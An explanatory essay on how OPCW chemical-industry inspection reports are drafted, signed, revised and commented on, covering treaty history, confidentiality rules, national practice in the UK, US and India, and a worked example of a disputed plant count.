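# OPCW inspection reports: preliminary findings, the inspected state's comments, and what AI inspections could take from them

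## What an OPCW inspection report is and who handles it

An OPCW inspection report is the account that international inspectors write after visiting a site, often an ordinary chemical plant, to check that nobody there is making chemical weapons. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since April 1997. Before leaving the site, they give their hosts written preliminary findings. Some days later they complete a final inspection report, to which the inspected state's government may attach comments. The Convention requires everyone involved to keep the report confidential.

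The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons in war. The Convention also bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring them, and it requires member states to destroy their stocks and to destroy or convert the plants that made them.

### Why inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants

The ban on production brings in civilian industry because the same substances serve both purposes. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the treaty talks written for a United Nations research institute, pointed out that some chemicals in wide peaceful use, in pesticides for example, can also go into weapons, and that a firm could often convert a modern plant to weapons production within a short time. Thousands of installations might need watching. Checking all of them equally hard would have wasted inspectors' time and could have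 hampered legitimate business, so the negotiators ranked chemicals by the risk each one posed to the treaty, judging both how toxic it was and what people could use it for. Sweden had proposed a ranking of this kind in 1985. The result was three lists, called Schedules, and a later catch-all category. The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms, describes the four kinds of site:

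- Schedule 1 facilities produce chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, and every declared production facility is open to inspection.
- Schedule 2 plant sites make, process or consume weapons-capable chemicals with limited commercial uses, above thresholds that run from 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes a year depending on the chemical.
- Schedule 3 plant sites produce more than 200 tonnes a year of chemicals that have served as weapons but that industry uses in large quantities.
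- Other chemical production facilities make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that are on none of the lists, and inspectors visit them because the equipment could produce toxic ones.

Inspectors may spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site or "other chemical production facility", while Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit. A team usually has two to four members. The UK receives about ten inspections a year. Worldwide, the OPCW spent 3,053 inspector days on industry inspections in 2018, or 45 per cent of its inspection effort, according to OPCW (2019); the rest went on chemical weapons. The Convention also allows any member state to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or undeclared, but no state has yet done so, according to the UK National Authority. Industry inspection reports therefore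 come from routine visits to plants whose owners have already told the OPCW what they make.

### The people who handle a report, and the calendar

The inspection team writes the report under a mandate from the Director-General, who leads the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat. The inspected company briefs the team, opens its buildings and records, and answers questions. The National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW on the state's behalf, acts as an intermediary between the team and the company. In the UK, it usually sends two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down to stay with the inspectors throughout. India's National Authority instructs its escort officers to clear up any doubts that arise, but also to keep the inspection within the mandate and protect the plant's confidential information.

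After the inspection, the Director-General refers unresolved compliance questions to the Executive Council, a body of elected member states. The remaining member states take no part in the visit but rely on the process for assurance that others are complying with the treaty.

The deadlines come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the part of the treaty that governs inspections.

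| Deadline | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the inspection is complete | The two sides finish a debriefing on the written preliminary findings, and both sign them | Inspection team and inspected state, with site staff present |
| 10 days after the inspection | The inspectors complete the final inspection report and send it to the inspected state immediately | Inspection team |
| 30 days after the inspection | The report goes to the Director-General with the inspected state's comments annexed | Inspection team and inspected state |

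In practice the middle step can run slightly late. The UK National Authority tells companies to expect the final report "usually within two weeks". If the report contains uncertainties (points the inspectors could not confirm) or the host cooperated poorly, the Director-General must ask the inspected state for clarification. He or she informs the Executive Council without delay if the uncertainties remain or the facts suggest a breach.

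Inspectors need to base the report's findings on what they saw and measured themselves, because repeating the company's declaration would verify nothing. The company wants the figures to be right and its trade secrets left out. Its government wants both too, but it also worries because the report is a judgement on the state. An uncertainty can arise just because a plant kept inadequate records, but the UK National Authority warns firms that it suggests to every other member state that the country is not complying. In the UK, a firm that fails to keep adequate records is liable to prosecution, so the government's interest can diverge sharply from the company's.

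Other member states want evidence, and much of what they get is in summary form. OPCW figures for 2018, for example, show that the Technical Secretariat met its aims at every inspection and recorded issues requiring further attention (open points that the state must correct, such as a wrong or missing declaration) at 13 of them. Such totals offer some reassurance and reveal no trade secrets, but a sceptical government still has to rely on the inspectors' judgement.

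### How secrecy became part of the bargain

For most of the negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, states argued about whether to allow foreign inspectors at all. Until the end of the 1970s, the Soviet Union and its allies held that states could largely check themselves. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections on request that no state could refuse. The Soviet Union rejected the idea as too intrusive and a threat to peaceful economic activity, but its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted it in August 1987. Bernauer attributes this reversal mainly to internal changes in the socialist countries, and writes that states then agreed on intrusive inspection in principle but faced a dilemma over its risks. Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China feared that a hostile state would demand inspections to embarrass a rival or gather intelligence. Western governments,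 which had large private chemical industries, worried more about losing proprietary information.

Earlier arms control treaties offered limited help with protecting confidential information. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles kept inspectors out of missile factories, apart from permanent monitoring at the gates, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had no inspections of weapons production. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome, Greco (1991) reported a widely shared view that the chemical treaty could put confidential information at greater risk than any previous arms control agreement.

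The nearest precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had long visited civilian nuclear plants. Greco judged that the agency had kept secrets well, with few alleged cases of staff misconduct, none of them very significant. By 1991 governments were complaining instead that the agency treated its verification results as confidential, when they wanted earlier and fuller information about the spread of nuclear weapons. Greco concluded that negotiators could exaggerate the problem of protecting secrets and write confidentiality rules so strict that nobody outside would trust the inspections.

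France proposed in 1989 that the treaty should have a separate annex on confidential information, and the other negotiators took up the idea. The draft that Greco examined did not define confidential information in the abstract. Information would count as confidential if the state that supplied it said so, or if the Director-General judged that disclosure could cause damage. Greco found the text fragmentary. It had almost nothing on the duties of National Authorities, left the system for grading secrets until later, and did not mention proposals from the companies whose plants the inspectors would visit. He doubted that companies should have a formal role and suggested that states consider the companies' proposals where necessary. A separate paper on challenge inspections did not settle who could read the inspectors' report.

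### What the trial inspections showed

While diplomats were drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments tested the inspection procedures through national trial inspections. In each one, a state appointed its own experts to act as the international inspectors at one of its own sites. Two reports submitted to the Conference on Disarmament (1989) show in detail how a plant could protect its secrets and still prove that its declaration was accurate.

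West Germany held its trial inspection on 9 February 1989, at a plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical in short runs and some 30 other products the rest of the time. On a preparatory visit two weeks earlier, the inspectors and the plant's managers had agreed that the inspectors could read documents on quantities, but that these would stay locked up at the plant and be left out of the inspection report. The inspectors would not be told the reaction conditions (temperature, pressure, additives, duration). During the inspection, the managers covered the names of customers and of the supplier on the business papers but left the countries of destination visible. Five inspectors checked computer lists, weight cards and storage papers, compared the raw material coming in with the product going out, and confirmed the declared quantities within the technical margin of error. They found no trace of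 Schedule 1 chemicals in their samples.

The inspectors could check how much the plant had made without learning how it made it. They used a mass balance, which compares the quantity of feedstock with the quantity of product, using conversion factors from published chemistry. The West German experts thought significant fraud was nearly impossible in this case because a large chemical firm's records depend on one another in so many ways. They added that this argument did not apply to small firms or isolated production units.

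The French trial, in March 1989, was a harder test of the inspectors because the plant had hidden an anomaly for them to find. The product was a stand-in that was not on the treaty's lists. Three inspectors studied accounts from which the plant had removed prices and the names of suppliers and recipients. They took notes only in notebooks with numbered pages, which the plant collected at the end of each day, and no document left the site. They still detected the anomaly, a small diversion of an intermediate chemical, which the plant's representative then explained as an undeclared sale. But to check the output figures, they needed monthly returns going back several years, not just the 14 months of accounts they studied first.

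During the French trial, the plant's laboratory was too busy to analyse samples in time, so the inspectors used air samples instead, and the results arrived after the inspection had ended. The preparations and the visit took supervisory staff time equal to about three months of a plant manager's work. The inspectors also had no time to write their report, so they delivered it orally. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether a team and its host can agree on a written text before the team leaves, though it is good evidence about finding a diversion behind masked paperwork.

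Neither trial tested industry's greatest fear, that a foreign inspector might pass a secret to a competitor at home. The West German inspectors were government experts from the plant's own country. In France the inspectors and monitors were nearly all public servants under an oath of secrecy, and everyone signed a further promise on arrival. Both teams had also toured their sites beforehand, and the West German report acknowledged that an international team arriving at short notice would need more time.

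Other countries also ran trials. The papers of the Conference on Disarmament include one from Egypt and another that Australia submitted in February 1992, months before the talks ended. The UK held four trials at military sites using a technique called random selective access, in which inspectors see only part of a sensitive area but choose that part themselves, so the host cannot steer them away from a violation. According to Greco, the British government concluded that inspectors could do their job without exposing secrets, even where a state stored nuclear weapons, though the government was judging its own trials. The UK National Authority still offers the technique to chemical companies, where inspectors might pick one building or one filing cabinet instead of seeing everything.

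### What the negotiators settled on

The finished treaty includes the annex France had asked for, and the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that it binds member states as fully as the main articles do. Like the draft, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets either the state or the Director-General mark information as confidential. It allows documents that inspectors need only for one plant to stay locked up there, as the West German and French papers had proposed. It limits the inspection report to facts relevant to compliance and requires the Technical Secretariat, where necessary, to turn the contents into "less sensitive forms" before anyone outside the Secretariat and the inspected state receives them.

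But the annex also entitles member states to the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including general reports on the results of verification and every state's declarations. This at least partly answers Greco's warning about excessive secrecy. Pugwash's *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (1998) reports that participants at a meeting that year still felt the need to recall that the rules existed mainly to protect chemical firms' business information and were not meant to perpetuate secrecy about chemical weapons.

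The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that, despite these safeguards, senators at hearings in April 1997, weeks before the treaty took effect, were still being told that foreign competitors would use inspections for industrial espionage. The annex allows the inspected state, but not the company itself, to point out sensitive equipment to the inspectors and propose ways to protect it. A firm that wants something kept out of the report therefore has to persuade its National Authority first.

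## Why the inspectors, not the host, write the findings

The inspected state can read the findings before the inspectors leave, and it can attach comments to the final inspection report, but it cannot rewrite either document. Other member states need the report because, unlike the host, they don't already know what happens in its plant. If the host could delete a finding, a state that was making chemical weapons would get the same clean report as a state that was not, and other governments could learn nothing from it. States that comply with the treaty would lose most, because they accept inspections partly so that others will believe them. A deletion would also be very hard for other governments to spot, because they would never have seen the original text.

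The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspectors control of the evidence in other ways that fit the same reasoning. They choose which items to inspect. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot have an inspector removed from the team. The host's staff take the photographs, but the inspectors decide whether a picture shows what they asked for and can have it retaken. In return, the host's officials may watch everything the inspectors do, keep part of every sample and a copy of every photograph, and ask for copies of the data gathered about the plant. This lets them check the findings closely and explain exactly where they think the team went wrong.

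Inspectors can make mistakes, and the host knows its plant far better. The UK National Authority tells companies that a team arrives with little or no knowledge of the site's manufacturing processes, because states do not declare them. After a day at a plant, an inspector might well misunderstand a reaction or miscount the production units. This is a good reason to let the host point out errors, and inspectors do show it a draft before anyone signs. But it is a much weaker reason to let the host decide the wording, because a host that is right can usually prove it from its own records.

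Negotiators gave the host slightly more influence over the text in challenge inspections, where another state has raised a suspicion. According to the OPCW fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections*, the inspected state may then propose changes to the draft final report, and the Technical Secretariat should adopt them wherever possible. But the Secretariat still decides which changes are possible.

### The debriefing, step by step

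Paragraph 60 of the Convention's general inspection rules governs the meeting that ends an inspection. The team meets with representatives of the inspected state and the people responsible for the site to review the preliminary findings and clear up any ambiguities. The team must provide the findings in writing, on a standard form, with a list of the samples, copied documents and other material it will take away. The team leader signs the document, and the state's representative countersigns it. All of this must happen within the 24-hour limit.

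The Secretariat may already know a good deal by then. In the UK, teams send a situation report to headquarters at the end of each day. If inspectors cannot resolve an ambiguity on site, they must notify the Secretariat immediately, and the inspection report must include the open question, the host's explanation and copies of any photographs taken. A host therefore cannot keep a question out of the report by waiting for the inspection to end.

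The list of material to be taken away limits the evidence that the inspectors can use later. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, in the revised text of OPCW (2017), anything that the inspectors gathered but did not list and copy for the host is presumed irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors may not pass it on, even to one another, and must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision. In the UK, officials also check that the team has erased its computers' hard drives before it leaves. These rules protect the host, since the inspectors should not be able to produce a document in The Hague that the host never knew they had.

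The host's countersignature shows only that it has taken notice of the preliminary findings. The host signs the form under the words "Notice taken", and paragraph 60 gives the signature the same limited purpose. The host can therefore sign and still dispute any of the findings.

The countersignature means only that the host has seen the text, which suits both sides. An official can sign a document that he or she thinks is wrong without conceding anything. If signing meant agreement, a host could block the findings by refusing to sign, and the inspectors would have to bargain over facts with less than a day to go. Paragraph 60 sets no penalty for refusing, but a refusal would gain the host very little, because the final inspection report does not need the host's signature.

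In practice the two sides usually seem to agree on a text. The UK National Authority describes the draft as "agreed" before the team issues it. The *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security provides for American firms, describes a similar process in which American officials suggest changes, the inspectors complete the document, and both team leaders sign two copies. The handbook also tells companies that inspectors do not give a pass or fail grade. Agreement is easier for everyone, but the treaty does not require it.

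### What the inspectors fill in

The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015) contains the form for "other chemical production facilities", which make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. Inspectors began using the form in January 2015. The Secretariat had reviewed its 2011 forms with input from member states and replaced much of the narrative with tables to make reports shorter and more consistent. Standard tables also leave a team less room to make one country's plant sound more suspicious than another's.

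The preliminary findings begin with the company's briefing and a description of the site, including its owner, location, number of workers and main products. The inspectors then describe the production plants, including the type of reaction, the process and the equipment, followed by storage, waste treatment, laboratories and even the medical centre. In another table, they list the records they reviewed, with the date of each, why they looked at it, and whether they took it away or left it on site in a jointly sealed container.

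After this comes a table with two columns, "declared" and "verified". The first contains what the state told the OPCW about the plant site. In the second, the inspectors write either "as declared" or a correction. The rows cover:

- the owner's name, the address and the geographical coordinates;
- the main activities and the total production of organic chemicals, expressed as codes;
- the approximate number of plants that make such chemicals;
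- the number of plants that make organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and how much they produce.

The last row matters because well-known chemical weapons contain these elements. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. The form uses broad production ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes a year, so readers can judge a plant's scale without learning its exact output. Below the table, the inspectors comment on any inconsistency. They also report whether they found Schedule 1 chemicals, the results of any sampling, and what the state should add to future declarations.

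The two columns make it hard to present a company's claim as the inspectors' finding. But the word "verified" can cover evidence of very different strength. At a Schedule 1 facility, the forms in the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) have inspectors weigh containers of the chemical and record the gross weight, the weight of the empty container, the net weight, the figure in the facility's records, and the difference between that figure and the net weight. Inspectors also have to explain how precise the measurement was and keep measured values separate from those taken from the facility's records.

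At an ordinary organic chemicals plant, "verified" often means that the inspectors checked the declaration against the company's own paperwork. The OPCW's fact sheet describes inspections there as more qualitative and says inspectors can check records only if the host agrees. The UK National Authority notes that they take samples only occasionally. So although the inspectors write the findings, some of their evidence still depends on the host. The table of records helps because a supervisor in The Hague can at least see which documents the inspectors relied on when they wrote "verified".

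The preliminary findings end with three sections on what went wrong or remains open. "Pending issues" covers unresolved discrepancies and inspection aims the team could not meet, and can include each side's position. The incidents section covers events that affected the team's work, including disputes over its legal immunities and any equipment the host excluded at the airport. The last section describes how well the state cooperated. If officials refused to allow an interview or let staff answer a question, the inspectors may record the refusal there, along with any explanation.

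The passages about the host's conduct would be the least useful part of the report if the host could edit them. A missing record might mean that the company keeps its files badly or that someone did not want the inspectors to see it. Readers cannot weigh these explanations unless the inspectors are free to describe how the host behaved.

### How the two documents differ

The final inspection report uses most of the same tables, but the 2015 templates differ in a few important ways.

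| | Preliminary findings | Final inspection report |
|---|---|---|
| Opening summary | None | Includes open points and the state's cooperation |
| Open points | One section of "pending issues" | Separate sections for issues requiring further attention and for uncertainties |
| Comments from the inspected state | Annex | Annex |
| Differing observations by inspectors | No annex | Annex |
| Initials on each page | Team leader and the state's representative | Team leader |
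| Signatures | Team leader, then the state's representative to show that he or she has taken notice | Team leader |
| Printed copies | Two | One original |

The 2016 templates for Schedule 1 inspections follow the same pattern. The OPCW began using them in January of that year, and those for Schedules 2 and 3 in May. It does not appear to have published a newer set.

The difference that matters most to the host concerns the pending issues. The host countersigns a list of them that does not say how serious each one is. The inspectors decide that later, while they prepare the final report at the Secretariat. Before leaving, the team leader may give an opinion on whether a pending issue is likely to become an issue requiring further attention or an uncertainty, but only orally and only if he or she thinks it appropriate.

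Suppose a company has declared three plants making organic chemicals, and the inspectors find a fourth. They correct the number in the "verified" column. The UK National Authority's guide lists a wrong number of plants as a minor difference that inspectors commonly find, especially on first visits. For such differences, the OPCW usually recommends a correction in the company's next declaration, under the mildest of its three markings, "gather further information". But the guide also gives an undeclared plant doing declarable work as an example of an issue requiring further attention, for which the state must correct and resubmit the declaration. The fourth plant could fit either description, so someone has to judge how much the omission matters.

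Making this judgement away from the plant lets the inspectors compare the case with earlier ones, without anyone from the company in the room pressing for a milder grade. The drawback is that the host has to argue about the facts before it knows how much they will count against it. A company might let a minor correction pass on site, then object strongly once it sees that correction listed as an issue requiring further attention.

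### Who decides what is relevant

Paragraph 62 of the Convention's inspection rules sets the 10-day deadline for the final report and governs its contents. The report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, as provided for under the inspection mandate. It must also describe how the inspected state cooperated, and inspectors may attach differing observations.

The relevance test protects the host from a team that writes down everything it sees. An inspector who notices a clever piece of engineering while checking for Schedule 1 chemicals should not describe it if it has no bearing on the treaty. Under the confidentiality policy, each team member is responsible for not seeking, recording or keeping irrelevant secrets. But the test limits both sides only if somebody has the last word on what is relevant. If the host had the last word, it could declare any unwelcome fact irrelevant and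 so edit the findings, which the treaty does not let it do.

Under section 11.7 of Part VI of the OPCW's policy, the inspection team must consult the inspected state fully, and the OPCW is responsible for confirming to the state that the information gathered is relevant to compliance under the mandate. If the inspectors still maintain after these consultations that a piece of information is relevant, the state may not object to its inclusion in the preliminary findings. The team must protect the information at whatever secrecy level the state prescribes, so the state can still restrict who reads it.

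The rule has limits. It mentions the preliminary findings and not the final report, though paragraph 62 applies the same relevance test there. It operates "within the framework of existing obligations" to demonstrate compliance, a phrase that a state's lawyers could cite if they think the inspectors have asked for more than the treaty requires. It also covers only information that the inspectors already have. Under the policy, a state may, consistent with its rights and obligations under the treaty, deny access to sensitive information unrelated to the treaty's aims.

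Because of this last limit, a host can't control whether a relevant fact goes into the findings once inspectors have seen it, so it has to protect any secrets before then. A nervous company may hide more than it needs to. But if it hides too much, the inspectors may be unable to confirm the declaration and may have to record an uncertainty, which would usually harm the state more than a confidential reference to a piece of equipment.

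### Changes made in The Hague

The preliminary findings can still change after the team returns. Its leader discusses them with supervisors and, according to the UK National Authority, "may then modify the report to reflect these discussions". According to the OPCW's fact sheet, the whole team briefs both the Inspectorate, to which the inspectors belong, and the Verification Division, which gives teams technical briefings before they set out. The team then drafts the final report under strict security.

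Review by supervisors makes sense as quality control. A few inspectors write the preliminary findings in a day or less, about a plant they may never have visited before. Supervisors who read reports from many countries can notice when one team has treated as serious something another team would have considered minor. They can also catch arithmetical errors and remove details irrelevant to compliance. Hosts benefit too, since few governments want the gravity of a finding to depend on which inspectors came.

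The host runs the risk that people who never saw the plant will influence the account of it after the company's staff have lost their chance to explain things face to face. Paragraph 62 does not require the final report to match the preliminary findings, and neither form has a section for listing changes. To find out what has changed, the host must compare the two documents line by line, as the UK National Authority advises both officials and companies to do. The copy that both sides signed and initialled gives the host a fixed text to compare with, and the host can answer any change in an annexed comment. A short list of changes, with reasons, would make the comparison much easier without giving the host any power over the text.

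British officials do not seem to consider this a serious problem. They expect the two documents to be consistent because the main issues have already come up on site, and they report that the British side seldom suggests amendments to the final report. This is somewhat reassuring, but the UK also reports that the OPCW regards its cooperation as first-class and that most of its inspections end without unresolved issues, so its experience is a poor guide to what happens when a team and its host are in dispute.

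The preliminary findings matter more when the final report is delayed, because until it arrives they are the host's only written account of the inspection. During the pandemic the OPCW carried out only 82 of its planned industry inspections in 2020, and OPCW (2021) acknowledged that it could not issue some of the final reports within the Convention's deadline.

Keeping the text out of the host's hands does not protect it from pressure inside the OPCW. A cautious manager reviewing the report at headquarters could soften a finding as easily as sharpen it. The Convention offers two partial safeguards. It gives the inspectors the task of preparing the report, and the OPCW's form has the team leader sign it rather than a supervisor. It also allows inspectors' differing observations to go into an annex, so a team of three does not have to present a unanimous view.

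The annex for differing observations lets readers see that the evidence allowed more than one interpretation. But paragraph 62 says only that such observations "may be attached", and does not specify who decides if a supervisor or team leader objects. The host also cannot learn of a disagreement from the preliminary findings it countersigns, because they have no such annex. Such disputes can become bitter. United Nations (2020) records a complaint by Ian Henderson, a former OPCW team leader, about how the organisation compiled its final report on an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, though that was not a routine industry inspection.

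## What the inspected state and the company may correct or add

According to the UK National Authority, inspectors at many sites have a day at most to understand the plant, and they try to keep to the site's normal working hours. On a large site the team may split into two groups, so perhaps only one or two inspectors see a given building. Under the OPCW's form, the team also prints its preliminary findings in English, so officials in many countries must check technical wording in a foreign language, often late in the day, before the team leaves.

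An uncorrected error in the report can harm both the inspected state and the company. Suppose a team asks to see a building, the escort misunderstands, and the inspectors write that they did not get in. They may then have to record an uncertainty, which other governments could read as a sign of a violation. The company could also face criminal charges. In the UK, a firm that does not give inspectors enough access is liable to prosecution. In India, anyone who refuses, delays or obstructs an inspection commits an offence, according to *Verification*, an official summary of the inspection system by India's National Authority.

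Mistakes can also carry over into later years. The OPCW chooses sites to inspect partly by analysing their declarations, so a company that copies a mistaken correction into its next declaration could make its site look riskier than it is. The form also lets inspectors leave unresolved issues for the next team to pursue.

The inspected state can point out errors while the findings are still a draft, ask for copies of the inspectors' data, and attach written comments to the final inspection report. There is a good case for allowing this even if mistakes are rare, because the inspected state suffers most of the harm from each one. Outsiders can't tell how often inspectors make mistakes, because the reports are confidential, and there does not seem to be a published case of an inspected state catching a serious one.

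### Correcting the draft on site

The company's first chance to prevent errors is the pre-inspection briefing, which can last up to three hours. The UK National Authority advises companies to give the team copies of the presentation, a detailed site map, and a list of plants with the approximate annual production of each. During the inspection, the team must promptly raise any ambiguity with the state's representative, who must clear it up. If the representative objects that a question to the staff is irrelevant but the team leader insists on it, the team puts the question in writing and the state replies. The host can refer to that exchange when it reads the draft.

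The Chemical Weapons Convention entitles the host to review the preliminary findings and clarify ambiguities, but it does not mention editing a draft. Editing is a custom that works in much the same way in Britain, the United States and India. British officials and company staff look for inaccuracies and sensitive business information, and can suggest amendments. In the United States, officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security consult the company and raise any errors with the team leader. In India, officials and company staff review the findings together before an escort officer countersigns them. India had received 383 industry inspections by 18 June 2024, 217 of them at plants making unlisted organic chemicals.

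A correction at this stage helps the host more than any later one because it changes the inspectors' own report. Once the team leader has fixed a wrong figure, nobody in The Hague will ask the host to explain it.

Other member states cannot see the correction, because the form has no space for what the first draft said. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the inspectors dropped a sentence because it was wrong or because they gave in to persistent pressure from the officials. The inspectors are free to reject any suggestion, which reduces the risk of their giving in but does not remove it.

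A host that fails to persuade the team also needs a written record of its objection, because people soon forget what was said in a meeting. The annex for comments or the section on pending issues is a sensible place for it. The signed copy will then show that the host disagreed from the start, not only after it learned how seriously the OPCW took the point.

### Copies of the evidence

Paragraph 50 of the Convention's general inspection rules entitles the inspected state to copies, if it asks, of the information and data that the Technical Secretariat has gathered about its facilities. The state can use these copies to show where the inspectors misread a photograph or production log. Without them, the two sides in a dispute would often have only their conflicting accounts to rely on.

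The paragraph sets no deadline, so a state could presumably ask for copies after the team has gone home. It covers information "gathered" about the facility, which does not clearly include the inspectors' discussions with their supervisors. The state can therefore check what the inspectors saw, but it may not learn how they reached a conclusion. The right to copies belongs to the state, so a company that wants the data has to ask its National Authority.

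The OPCW's confidentiality policy adds a stricter rule for confidential information (Part VI, section 11.8). If the state regards information as confidential and has not received a copy, the information may not leave the site without the state's consent. Suppose an inspector sketches the pipework around a reactor, and the company considers the layout a trade secret. The team can give the state a copy, get its consent, or leave the sketch behind.

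The rule does not give the host a veto over relevant evidence, because handing over a copy is enough. But it does mean the host should always know which of its secrets the inspectors have taken, which helps it write comments and trace any later leak.

Paper is easy to copy, but the policy defines information so broadly that it includes dust, filters and chemical traces on equipment. A residue on an instrument might reveal an ingredient that has nothing to do with the treaty. For such cases the policy offers several practical measures:

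- The team can clean its equipment more thoroughly, change clothes before or after a particular task, or leave personal belongings outside an area.
- It can send an instrument to the Secretariat under joint seal for decontamination, and a representative of the state may watch the work.
- It can leave behind a detachable part that carries confidential information unrelated to the treaty.
- If nothing else works, it can leave the whole instrument at the site.

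The policy forbids anyone to abuse these procedures or use them to delay the inspection. But the procedures cannot control what an inspector remembers. Once an inspector has seen an unusual reactor, for example, the host depends on the inspector's duty of secrecy.

British practice gives the company a little more control than the policy requires. Section 11.8 concerns the state's consent, but the UK National Authority says its officials make sure the team takes no information or documents away without the plant site's full consent.

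### Comments on the final report

After the team has left, the inspected state's main right is to comment on the final report under paragraph 63. It receives the report immediately, and any written comments it "may immediately make" on the findings become an annex to the report and go with it to the Director-General. The rules confine the report to facts relevant to compliance, but paragraph 63 does not restrict the comments in this way or limit their length.

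The inspectors do not have to reply to the inspected state's comments or change their report, though. The comments also do not reach readers who see only yearly totals.

Companies have no equivalent right to comment. Paragraph 63 refers only to the inspected state, and under the confidentiality policy, any information a state gives the OPCW must come from an official representative. The Secretariat keeps a register of these official sources. A plant manager can speak at the debriefing and answer inspectors' questions with officials present, but any written comment must be in the government's name.

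This makes sense because the treaty binds states, and it would be awkward for the Secretariat if a company and its government sent it conflicting accounts of the same building. But the government is hardly neutral. The British department that escorts the inspectors can also prosecute companies under the Chemical Weapons Act, according to the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. In India, the escort who clears up inspectors' doubts is by law an "enforcement officer", according to *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the National Authority's training manual for these officials. A company with messy records might hesitate to explain itself frankly to such a person. Officials might also prefer to concede a small point that hurts the company rather than argue about it with the OPCW.

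How much influence a company has therefore depends largely on national rules. The United States has the most explicit one. As of July 2026, *Post-inspection activities* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to send the company the final report and give it at least seven working days to comment. The Bureau will consider the company's views "to the extent possible" when making its own comments on the report.

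This guarantees the company a chance to comment but very little else. The Bureau does not promise to pass the comments on or to explain any omissions. It also sends the company a letter listing the issues that need action, such as a declaration to amend, and the rule does not require it to wait for the company's comments. Companies could easily overlook their right to comment, because the Bureau's handbook says only that they will get a copy of the final report "for record".

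The UK sets no minimum period. Its undated guide names a department that the government created in 2023, so it should reflect fairly recent practice. The company and the National Authority can each comment on the final report or suggest amendments, though amendments at this stage are rare. If nobody has comments or anything left to do, the report goes to the Director-General, and the OPCW and the National Authority close their files.

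India's public guidance describes the state receiving the final report for comment but does not mention a role for the company at that point. According to the training manual, the Secretariat takes up any unresolved issues with the National Authority and otherwise archives the report. Indian officials may well consult companies informally, but companies have no published deadline or procedure to rely on.

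| What the public rules and guidance offer the company | UK | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the draft on site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy of the preliminary findings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy of the final report | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Chance to comment on the final report | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Minimum time to comment | None | 7 working days | None |

American companies have the clearest formal rights, but British companies may do just as well in practice, because the UK handles few inspections and the officials who would write its comment have usually been at the plant throughout the inspection.

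### A disputed count, from draft to annexed comment

The example of the invented company, which declared three plants before inspectors found a fourth, also shows how these rights work together. In this version, the company disputes the count.

Both sides could be acting in good faith, because the form lists the number of plants, and a plant can contain several units. British and American officials tell companies that a unit is the set of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a "relatively self-contained" area or building with one or more units and supporting facilities, such as storage and a small laboratory. The company has put new reactors in a separate building next to its third plant. It counts them as a second unit of that plant because they share its storage tanks and control room. The inspectors count the building as a fourth plant because it is separate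 and has its own reactors.

The inspection ends at 5 p.m. on Monday 1 March. In the draft, the inspectors put "3" in the "declared" column and "4" in the "verified" column, and add the sentence "The declaration omits the plant in the new building." The site manager objects, and the state's representative shows the team leader a plan of the shared tanks and pipes. The team leader accepts that the tanks are shared but still thinks the building is self-contained enough to count. She keeps the "4", softens the sentence to "The declaration does not list the new building as a plant", and records the host's view under pending issues. The representative asks for copies of the photographs and notes about the building. Both sides sign before 5 p.m. on Tuesday.

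The final report arrives on Thursday 11 March, the tenth day. It still contains the "4" and now lists the missing plant as an issue requiring further attention. The company writes two pages to its government, including a complaint that one inspector was rude. Officials drop the complaint, check the rest against the site plan, and send the OPCW a short comment: "The new building houses a second unit of plant 3 and shares its tanks and control room. The state therefore considers the declared number correct." The report and this comment must reach the Director-General by Wednesday 31 March, the thirtieth day. The "4" stays in the table, but anyone who reads the whole document will know that the state disagrees and why.

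The inspectors can use 10 of the 30 days, and the host has the other 20. The Convention does not divide those 20 days between the company and the government. If the plant were in the United States and officials forwarded the report on the day it arrived, the company's seven working days would end on Monday 22 March, leaving the government nine days. In practice, British and American officials expect the final report after about two weeks, and a delay like that shortens the host's time.

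| Who has the report | If it arrives on day 10 | If it arrives on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 1 to 11 March (10 days) | 1 to 15 March (14 days) |
| Company, with the US minimum of 7 working days | 11 to 22 March (11 days) | 15 to 24 March (9 days) |
| Government | 22 to 31 March (9 days) | 24 to 31 March (7 days) |

These figures assume no public holidays and no delay in passing the report along. In the United States, the report goes first to the State Department, which is the National Authority, and then to the Bureau. The government must also use its share of the time to check the company's claims, agree on the wording and get the comment to The Hague.

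The word "immediately" in paragraph 63 makes the host's position a little less secure, because a strict reading could exclude a comment that arrives on day 29. But the American rule would make little sense if the OPCW refused comments that came a week and a half after the report, so the Bureau presumably expects some flexibility. Paragraph 63 does not provide for comments that arrive after day 30.

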